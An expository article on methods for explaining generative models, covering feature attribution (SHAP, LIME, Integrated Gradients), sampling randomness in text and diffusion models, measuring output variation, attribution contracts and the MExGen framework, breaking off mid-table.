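# Explaining how generative models produce their outputs: random sampling, internal trajectories and tests of the explanations

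## How generative models produce an output, and what explanations of predictive models assume

A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, is a machine-learning model that defines a probability distribution over outputs and produces an output by drawing from it. A predictive model returns one fixed score or label for a given input. Most methods for explaining models were developed for predictive models. Many of them are forms of feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to some quantity that the model computes. These methods suit generative models poorly because generative models usually build an output over many steps, with random choices along the way, so one input can lead to many outputs. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review of 63 articles, notes that researchers often apply the older methods to generative models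 anyway.

### A credit score and its Shapley values

Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, using the applicant's debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income) and number of missed payments. Its output is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment:

$$f = -3 + 2 \times \text{debt ratio} + \text{missed payments}$$

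An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.8 and one missed payment scores −0.4, which corresponds to a default probability of about 40%. The average applicant has a debt ratio of 0.4 and 0.2 missed payments, for a score of −2.0 and a default probability of about 12%. The explanation has to account for the 1.6 difference between the two scores.

Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory, divide that gap among the features. The features are switched one at a time from their average values to the applicant's, and each feature's contribution is the resulting change in the score, averaged over every possible order. Here the debt ratio contributes 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8 and the missed payment contributes 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, whichever is switched first. Running the model again on the same applicant gives the same score, −0.4, and the same two contributions.

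The order starts to matter once features interact. Add the product of the two features to the score, and the gap between the applicant and a reference applicant with average values grows to 2.32. The debt ratio now contributes 0.88 if it switches first and 1.2 if it switches second, so its Shapley value is 1.04, and the missed payment gets the remaining 1.28. For a set of features $F$, the general formula is

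$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in $S$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP on this formula. They showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the contributions plus the base value equal the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model raises its contribution or leaves it the same. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice SHAP often estimates the sum from a random sample of them. That randomness sits in the explainer. The credit model itself has none.

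### LIME, saliency maps and Integrated Gradients

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. It makes altered copies of the input (a text with some words deleted, an image with some patches greyed out) and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to the results, counting copies close to the original input more heavily, and presents those weights as the explanation. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

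A saliency map uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took an image classifier's score for one class and computed its derivative with respect to every pixel, which requires only one backward pass through the network. The map shows the size of the derivative at each pixel, using the largest value across the three colour channels, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

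Gradients miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, yet the output is higher than at $x = 0$, and $x$ is the only possible reason. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

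$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change. This illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

With the average applicant as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0.8 and 0.8 on the credit score, just as Shapley values do. The two methods can disagree on other functions, such as one that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits the first number with the entire change in output, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

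All four methods assume there is one number to explain. For a classifier with many classes, the analyst picks one class's score. The methods also need a list of input features that is set before the model runs and does not change during the run. Finally, they treat the model as a single evaluation from input to score. Integrated Gradients may call the model 20 to 300 times and LIME thousands of times, but each call is a complete, repeatable prediction.

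Other assumptions vary by method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution depends on assumptions, because someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with. In the credit example, if the average applicant is replaced with one who has the same debt ratio of 0.4 but no missed payments, the debt ratio contributes 0.8 and the missed payment contributes 1.0, so the missed payment becomes the bigger factor.

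The methods don't always work well even on the models they were made for. Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff, compared SHAP, LIME and two other methods in their post *Explainability in machine learning*, using synthetic data where the true importance of each feature was known. Across 500 runs, the methods ranked the features almost perfectly when the features were independent. When the features had a typical correlation of only about 0.20, the median rank agreement mostly fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. Debt ratios and missed payments are probably more strongly correlated than that, so a lender should be cautious about a neat result like 0.8 and 0.8 from a model less transparent than this one.

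### Text: one draw per token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce tokens in order, each one depending on everything before it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes the probability of an output $y$ of $n$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

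where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already generated. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and appends it to the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text. A generated token is thus an output of one step and an input to every later step, which already breaks the assumption of a fixed list of features.

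Two settings commonly reshape the probabilities before the draw. Temperature $\tau$ divides the logits $u_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

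Suppose a model is writing a letter and has reached "Your loan application has been". The candidates for the next word are "approved" with probability 0.6, "declined" with 0.3 and "deferred" with 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A top-p threshold of 0.85 then removes "deferred", because the first two already cover 0.98. After rescaling, "approved" has 0.8 and "declined" has 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "approved" if it is below 0.8 and "declined" otherwise. With the same model, prompt and settings, a draw of 0.37 therefore gives an approval letter and a draw of 0.91 gives a rejection. Without the temperature and top-p settings, 0.91 would have selected "deferred".

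Sampling noise is the set of random numbers that the software draws during generation. Once the model, the input and the settings are fixed, these numbers determine the output. The number of possible continuations grows quickly with the number of draws. If two candidates remain at each of ten draws, 1,024 different continuations are possible.

Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, but it can make the text worse. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, generated passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that searching for high-probability text produced bland passages that got stuck in loops. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent passages, because tens of thousands of improbable tokens have a fair amount of probability in total. They proposed top-p sampling to avoid both problems.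 GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, but its failures show why randomness became a standard part of text generation.

### Images: from noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software mixes a real image $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Each pass, called a denoising step, produces a less noisy state, and the sequence of states is the trajectory. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps and added fresh noise at every step except the last. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels then requires about three million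 random numbers.

The fresh noise turned out to be optional. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the denoising step so that the random part stands on its own:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction, $\hat{x}_0$ is the clean image that this prediction implies, and $z$ is new random noise. One choice of $\sigma_t$ gives the random sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ removes the last term, so the starting noise determines the final image. Both samplers use the same trained network, so an analyst cannot tell from its weights whether the sampling steps are random.

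A prompt enters as an extra input $c$ to the network at every denoising step. Many systems strengthen its effect with classifier-free guidance, the method of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained one network both with and without the condition, by randomly blanking it out for some training examples. During generation, the sampler combines the two predictions:

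$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

If the network predicts 0.5 for some pixel's noise with the prompt and 0.3 without it, a weight $w = 2$ gives 0.9. The prompt raises the prediction, and the weight raises it further. Higher weights produce cleaner images with less variety among them, much as a low temperature does for text. Reducing the random noise in a diffusion sampler makes the images blurry instead.

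Diffusion also works for text. A masked-diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks, predicts all the words at once, blanks out the least confident predictions and repeats until no blanks are left. It therefore need not fix the words in order from left to right. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure for LLaDA, an early model of this kind. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*.

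Two older families of models generate images from a random latent code, a list of numbers that represents a whole image. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) groups them as latent-variable models. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that maps an image to a distribution over codes and a decoder that maps a code back to an image. To generate an image, the decoder is run on a randomly drawn code. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random codes into images and a second network that learns to distinguish these from real images, and the two are trained against each other. Both families generate an image in a single pass. Many diffusion systems also use latent codes, denoising a compressed code and then decoding it into pixels.

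### Randomness and path length

*Explainable Generative AI* attributes the difficulty of explaining these models partly to "multi-step stochastic processes". The phrase joins two properties that can occur separately.

| Model and sampler | Random draws per output | Network evaluations per output |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-risk model | none | 1 |
| Language model, always taking the likeliest token | none | one per token |
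| Language model with sampling | one per token | one per token |
| GAN or VAE decoder | one code, at the start | 1 |
| Diffusion model, deterministic sampler | starting noise only | often 10 to 100 |
| Diffusion model, random sampler | starting noise, then more at nearly every step | up to 1,000 |

Classifier-free guidance doubles the evaluations in the two diffusion rows and adds no randomness.

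Song and colleagues generated images from the same starting noise using different numbers of sampling steps. With their deterministic sampler, the images had similar high-level features regardless of the number of steps. This was not true of the random sampler. In the deterministic case, then, much of the large-scale content depends on the starting noise, and the number of steps mostly affects the fine detail.

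Developers have since shortened the path much further. *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (2026) reports a text-to-image model that scores 0.74 with one step and 0.90 with four on GenEval, which tests whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt. With four steps, it rivals a baseline that takes 30. A one-step model still produces a different image for each draw of noise, but it has no intermediate states to search for the point where a dog became a cat. A language model that always picks the most likely token has a long path to examine, but it gives the same output each time for a given prompt, so there are no other draws to compare.

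Saving the sampling noise makes any of these outputs repeatable, as the credit score already was. An attribution method can then treat the finished text or image as the one output to explain. This gives a surface-level explanation, which links parts of the input to that output but leaves out the path and the outputs that other draws would have given. For the loan letter, it might highlight words in the prompt that favour "approved" without showing that one draw in five ends in a rejection.

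## Measuring how outputs vary and choosing what to explain

In the loan-letter example, the probabilities for a single word showed the chance of a rejection. In most text, one word's probabilities are not enough. A letter might open with thanks, discuss the applicant's income and give the decision three sentences later, after dozens of random draws. The simplest way to estimate the rejection rate is to run the model many times with the same prompt and settings but fresh random numbers, and count the approvals and rejections.

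The number of rejections affects what needs explaining. If 199 of 200 letters are approvals, the one rejection came from an unlikely random draw. If half are rejections, the prompt and the model leave the decision to random sampling.

### Sampling error

Suppose an outcome has true probability $p$ and the analyst draws $S$ independent outputs. The share of outputs with that outcome will differ from $p$ by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

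$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}$$

The error is largest when $p = 0.5$:

| Outputs drawn | Standard error | Approximate 95% range for the observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many outputs. If the true rejection rate is 0.2, the rate measured from 20 letters has a standard error of 0.09, so anything from two to six rejections would be unremarkable.

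In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this arithmetic on a language model answering two multiple-choice questions. They split 1,000 sampled continuations into separate batches and measured how far apart the batches' answer distributions were. The formula implies the gap should shrink as $S^{-0.5}$, and the fitted exponent was −0.49.

An analyst doesn't know $p$ and has to use the observed share instead, which makes the formula unreliable near 0 and 1. If all 20 letters are approvals, the formula gives an error of zero, but a model that rejects 5% of applicants has a 36% chance of producing 20 approvals in a row. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. For zero rejections in 20 letters, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.16. In their simulations with 100 data points,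 the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They were writing about benchmark scores, but repeated draws from one prompt produce the same kind of yes-or-no data.

The number of draws need not be fixed in advance. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a procedure for evaluating software-engineering systems, sets a minimum number of runs, a token budget and a target width for the confidence interval. The interval's width then determines when there are enough runs.

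Comparing two prompts takes more outputs than measuring one, because both rates contain error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Suppose one prompt gives 20% rejections and a reworded version gives 30%. With 200 letters from each, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of 4.3 points, which is fairly good evidence that the rewording mattered. With 20 letters from each, the standard error is 14 points, larger than the difference.

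### Sorting outputs into outcomes

Before counting outputs, the analyst needs a rule for which ones to treat as the same. For multiple-choice questions, the answer options provide that rule. For open-ended text, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, pass each output to a classifier that scores one characteristic, such as toxicity, sentiment or political leaning. The classifier can be another model or a person. The generative model and classifier together are much more like the credit model because they turn a prompt into a score, although the score still varies from run to run.

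Measuring how images vary requires a similar choice. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) pairs each prompt with a named factor of variation, such as colour for "An image of an apple". A set of apple pictures can vary in background and lighting but show only red apples, so people asked simply whether the set is diverse might reasonably disagree.

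An analyst who has no categories in mind can use software to group answers by meaning. A common method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The 2025 paper *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reports that three such methods agreed with a human rater on about 79 to 89% of pairs of answers.

That may be good enough for some purposes, but the tools can make mistakes where accuracy matters. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested off-the-shelf tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. The contradictory pairs differed only in the key fact, such as whether Paris or Madrid is the capital of France. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.91. An entailment model had the opposite problem, scoring equivalent answers of different lengths at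 only 0.29. A sentence encoder would probably group together two loan letters that differ only in "approved" and "declined".

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that processes each answer together with the question. Swapping it into existing methods improved their uncertainty estimates in 120 of 126 settings. For a loan letter, a classifier that identifies only the decision is probably simpler and safer.

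Drawing more outputs does not correct sorting errors. If the true rejection rate is 20% and the classifier mislabels one in ten letters of each kind, the measured rate will settle at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. At 1,000 letters the sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points, so the result will look precise but be six points too high. Reading a few dozen letters by hand is a quick way to check for such errors.

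### When the spread of outputs matters

Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks: ten PhD students, two industry scientists and one faculty member. They cared about the variation in outputs for different reasons. People who used models to create synthetic data needed variety, because a dataset of near-identical film reviews is of little use. One participant had built a panel of simulated scientific experts and wanted to know whether they all gave the same advice. Others were building systems for end users and wanted the meaning to stay constant while the wording varied.

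The spread of outputs also mattered for comparing prompts and models. One interviewee complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another. Another interviewee, before she had programmatic access to ChatGPT, recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to look for rare behaviour.

Most participants drew fewer outputs, often five to ten, to get a general sense of a prompt. With ten outputs, an estimated proportion has a standard error of 0.16 at $p = 0.5$, and the sample will miss a one-in-twenty outcome about 60% of the time. Ten outputs are enough to notice that nearly every story has the same hero, but too few to compare two similar prompts or look for rare failures.

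The interviewees had no shared definition of a distribution over text. They cared about typical outputs, spread, points of divergence and outliers, but judged these mostly by reading the outputs. One had seen stories with many different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wasn't sure whether to call them similar. This is a small sample of experts, so it's better evidence of what experts need than of how common each need is.

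Reif and colleagues then built GROVE, a tool that draws many outputs as one graph. It splits each output into words, merges words from different outputs when they match or have similar meanings, and makes frequent words larger. Each output remains a continuous path from left to right, which matters because a merged graph also contains routes that join the beginning of one output to the end of another, combinations the model never produced. With a prompt for a made-up historical figure, the graph clearly shows that most of the characters are called Elara.

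In three online studies, crowdworkers used both the graph and a plain list of the same outputs:

| Task | People in the accuracy comparison | Accuracy with the graph, relative to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more diverse | 36 of 47 | 12 points higher |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 of 44 | 5.7 points lower |
| Compare two sets of 20 outputs in detail | 40 of 40 | 10 points lower |

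The comparison left out people who ran out of time with one of the displays, which removed 18 of the 44 in the second study. The diversity result also depends on a rough answer key, in which the set with the higher temperature always counted as more diverse, even though the two temperatures differed by only 0.1. Temperature made almost no difference in one of the same paper's examples. A model asked to name a Greek god or goddess kept returning Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, with small changes in phrasing.

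Still, the split between tasks makes sense, because a graph shows repetition at a glance and a list is better for checking what a particular output contains. GROVE includes both, though the studies tested them separately. Its graph becomes unreadable for long outputs that diverge early, such as free-form stories about Seattle.

### Choosing the question

Once the analyst knows how outputs vary, there are several things to explain, and they call for different procedures.

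| Question | For the loan letter | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Why this token? | Why "declined" after "has been"? | Feature attribution for one prediction |
| Why this whole output? | Why this particular letter? | Feature attribution for the full text, or a rerun of a changed prompt with the same sampling noise |
| Why this range of outputs? | Why is one letter in five a rejection? | Changing parts of the prompt, drawing new outputs and comparing the rates |
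| Which step decided it? | Where did rejection become almost certain? | Keeping the first part of the letter and drawing the rest again many times, from successive positions; for images, doing the same from successive denoising steps |
| Which internal feature carried it? | Did something in the network represent high risk, and did it affect the decision? | Decomposing the network's activations into learned features, then altering them |
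| Which training data shaped it? | Which example letters taught the model to write this way? | Training-data attribution, with retraining as a check |

Different questions about the same letter can have different answers. Suppose the sampler drew "Unfortunately" as the first word, with a probability of 0.2, and the model then wrote that the application "has been declined". The word "Unfortunately" may best explain why "declined" appeared. The draw of "Unfortunately" was the step that decided the outcome. A missed payment in the prompt may explain why that draw had a 20% chance.

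The question about the range replaces one that works well for predictive models. With a credit model, a rejected applicant can learn that the loan would have been approved if the amount had been $16,000 lower. With a generative model, running the same prompt again might also change the rejection to an approval. Goethals and colleagues therefore ask how much a change to the prompt shifts the probability of an outcome. An answer might be that removing the missed payment lowers the rejection rate from 20% to 4%, reported with the sampling error of both figures.

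### The attribution contract

Even "why this token?" is ambiguous when the method is feature attribution. Nguyen proposes that every attribution come with an attribution contract, a statement of five choices whose initials spell SCOPE:

- The score is the number that the method divides among the features, such as a token's logit or its log-probability.
- The conditioning is whatever the analyst holds fixed. The software still feeds these tokens to the model at their real values, but it doesn't vary them and they get no credit.
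- The output is the thing to explain, which could be one token, a phrase or a whole response.
- The process is how the model generates, for example from left to right or by repeated denoising.
- The eligible features are the parts that may receive credit.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The table gives three contracts for this example, all with left-to-right generation as the process.

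| | Local next-token | Prompt-conditioned | Whole span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir", given all earlier text | the same | log-probability of the full French sentence, given the prompt |
| Held fixed | nothing | "Le chien est" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Eligible features | prompt and "Le chien est" | prompt | prompt |

Under the local next-token contract, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit to "Le chien est", which is reasonable because a French sentence that begins that way is likely to continue with an adjective. Under the prompt-conditioned contract, with the same model, translation and attribution method, the credit goes mainly to "black", the word that "noir" translates. The whole-span contract adds up the log-probabilities of all the French tokens, so "dog" can also receive credit.

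Diffusion language models need different contracts because they have no fixed next token. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst could attribute an intermediate, partly blank version of the text to the prompt and the versions before it. The analyst could also attribute "Paris" to the denoising steps, by disturbing a group of steps and measuring how much the log-probability of "Paris" changes. A third option is to attribute "Paris" to the prompt alone, in which case "France" would presumably get much of the credit.

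A contract defines what the attribution is about, so any test of the attribution has to use the same score and the same eligible features. The analyst still has to decide which contract suits a given purpose.

### How much the contract changes the result

Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, with 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Nguyen then used Integrated Gradients to attribute each answer token's logit to all the tokens before it, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

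| Part of the input | Share of total attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens, such as the marker that opens the text | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

The template tokens carry no content, and models are known to direct a lot of attention to the opening marker regardless of the text. When these tokens are excluded, the model's own words received 45% of the remaining attention and the question received 39%. A user who checked this map to find out which part of the prompt mattered would largely see attention to the model's answer.

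The share probably rises in longer outputs. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) recomputed attributions for each token in a generated passage and found that early tokens depended strongly on the prompt, while later ones depended increasingly on the text already generated.

One might expect that an analyst could simply ignore the generated tokens and read off the ranking of the prompt tokens. This doesn't work either. Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed, ran the attribution again and compared the two rankings of prompt tokens. Their Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.63. Changing the score had a similar effect:

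| Change | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the generated tokens fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit to log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit to probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability to probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The calculus explains why the score matters. Write $u_y$ for the logit of the chosen token and $p_y$ for its probability. Then

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla u_y - \sum_j p_j \nabla u_j, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y \, \nabla \log p_y$$

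A token's log-probability, unlike its logit, depends on how the token compares with its competitors. Suppose the word "application" in a prompt raises the logits of every candidate by the same amount. An attribution of the logit for "approved" would credit the word, but an attribution of the log-probability would not, because the probability of "approved" hasn't changed.

Switching from log-probability to probability can change how Integrated Gradients ranks the features. At any single point, the switch multiplies all the gradients by the same number, $p_y$. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and $p_y$ changes along the way, so the probability score gives more weight to the stretches where the token is already likely.

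These measurements cover one attribution method on short factual answers from one small model, so the 29% shouldn't be assumed to hold for a long report or a chat. Integrated Gradients also did not satisfy its completeness property on this model. Because the model always chose the most likely token, the experiment doesn't show how attributions vary across random draws. Even with these limits, a correlation of 0.47 between two ways of scoring the same token is low enough that a list of "the most important words" means little unless the scoring method is stated.

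### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen uses the term self-attribution fallacy for treating credit assigned to the model's own generated tokens as evidence about the prompt. In the main example, a hypothetical debugging case, a model summarises a document and includes a fact that isn't in the source. An engineer runs an attribution method on the false word. The method assigns most of the credit to the summary words just before it and very little to the document. The engineer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error and that the model made the fact up from its own text.

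The attribution may be correct but not answer the engineer's question. Suppose the summary says that a company was "founded in 2007", while the document says only that the company was founded two years before its 2010 merger. Under a local next-token contract, the words "founded in" get a lot of credit because they make a year very likely to come next. That explains why a year appeared there, but the engineer wants to know what in the document led to this false date. For that, the eligible features should be the document's words, with the summary held fixed up to the error. The attribution might then point to the sentence about the merger.

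The two explanations lead to different fixes. An engineer who blames the model's own text will probably adjust the generation settings, perhaps by lowering the temperature. But if the model is miscalculating the founding year from an indirect date in the document, a lower temperature could make the false year appear more consistently. Stating the year in the document would fix the error.

Holding the generated text fixed captures only the prompt's direct effect on the chosen word and omits any influence that passed through earlier generated words. For example, a model that reasons in steps might give a final answer that takes 70% of its influence from a sentence it wrote earlier and 30% directly from prompt sentence B. The earlier sentence was based 90% on prompt sentence A and 10% on B. Holding the generated text fixed attributes all of the prompt's influence to B and none to A. Tracing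 the influence back through the earlier sentence attributes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to A and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 to B.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this calculation for whole outputs. They run an ordinary attribution method at every generation step, including the earlier generated text among the eligible features, and arrange the results in a matrix $A$ whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of token $j$ on token $i$. The total influence along all paths is

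$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in the text. The test used maths word problems with irrelevant sentences added, and scored how evenly the attribution covered the sentences needed for the answer. Tracing through the generated text improved this score in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, by 40% on average. The score rewards equal credit for every necessary sentence, which is a debatable standard. The calculation also sets negative influences to zero, so a sentence that made the answer less likely is left out of the explanation.

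The same problem occurs across the turns of a conversation. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer, in turn 28, that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to turn 27, a confirmation of the cancellation that contains nothing about insurance. But the claim goes back to turn 24, where the assistant decided that the customer was eligible, based on the health reason the customer had given in turn 23 and an insurance record the system had looked up earlier.

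The method applies attribution repeatedly, tracing each assistant turn to the earlier turns it drew on, until it reaches something the user or the system prompt supplied. With two attention-based attribution methods, this raised the average share of original sources found in airline and retail conversations from 18% to 87%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people reviewed a sample of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's turns in these conversations, but smaller open models did the attribution. The traces are therefore evidence of where the supporting information sits in the transcript, and only indirect evidence of what GPT-4.1 computed.

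## Applying attribution methods built for predictive models, and where they stop

SHAP and LIME require a model whose output is a single, repeatable number. A chatbot summarising a document produces text that can change between runs, and its input may be thousands of words long. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems with MExGen, a framework that scores parts of a document by their effect on a summary or an answer.

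### MExGen: turning text into a number

A function that converts the output to a number is called a scalarizer. If the software can read the model's probabilities, MExGen can use the average log-probability of the original output $y$, which has $\ell$ tokens, given an altered input $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The software feeds the model its original output and records the probability of each token, so the model doesn't write anything new. If deleting a sentence from the document makes the original summary much less likely, the sentence gets a high score.

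Many commercial models return only text. For these, the model generates a new output from the altered input, and MExGen measures how similar the new output is to the original. One similarity measure, BERTScore, matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Another uses the probability that a second language model would generate the original output given the new one.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about the singer Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. The model originally answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Deleting an irrelevant part of the passage leaves the answer unchanged, so the similarity score is 1.0. Deleting "and raised" shortens the answer to "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. If the birthplace is deleted, the model replies that the context doesn't contain the answer, and the score falls to 0.01. Similarity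 scores can mislead, since the answer that scores 0.4 is still correct.

Different scalarizers often give different explanations. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings from log-probability and BERTScore was 0.58 for news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, and 0.47 for answers by Flan-T5-Large, another small model. An attribution contract for MExGen therefore has to specify the scalarizer.

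### Splitting long inputs

Computing exact Shapley values for a document of 20 sentences would take about a million calls to the model, one for each subset of sentences. MExGen makes fewer calls by scoring whole sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones. In the DistilBART tests, it split at most three sentences per article into phrases. For question answering, it split the most important sentence into words.

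MExGen can score the pieces with any of three algorithms. Leave-one-out deletes each piece in turn and records the fall in $S$, so 20 sentences require 21 calls. C-LIME fits a linear model as LIME does, but with 5 to 10 altered inputs per piece instead of thousands in total. It also deletes at most two or three pieces at a time, which keeps the altered inputs close to the original.

The third algorithm, L-SHAP, calculates a Shapley-style average over nearby pieces only. For a piece $s$ with neighbours $N_s$, and at most $K$ neighbours deleted at once, the score is

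$$\xi_s = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{A \subseteq N_s,\ |A| \le K} \binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1} \bigl[S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})})\bigr]$$

where $x^{(A)}$ is the input without the pieces in $A$. With two neighbours on each side and $K = 2$, each piece needs 11 comparisons. Twenty sentences therefore take at most 440 calls.

These shortcuts can give too little credit to repeated information. Suppose the second and fifteenth sentences of a document both give the year a company was founded. Deleting either one leaves the year in the document, so leave-one-out may give both a score near zero. L-SHAP has the same problem because the sentences are too far apart for it to delete them together. Exact Shapley values would include the cases where both are missing and divide the credit between them.

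### How well MExGen works

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the highest-ranked text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how far the output score fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP, an existing method from the SHAP software library, groups tokens into spans. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
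|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
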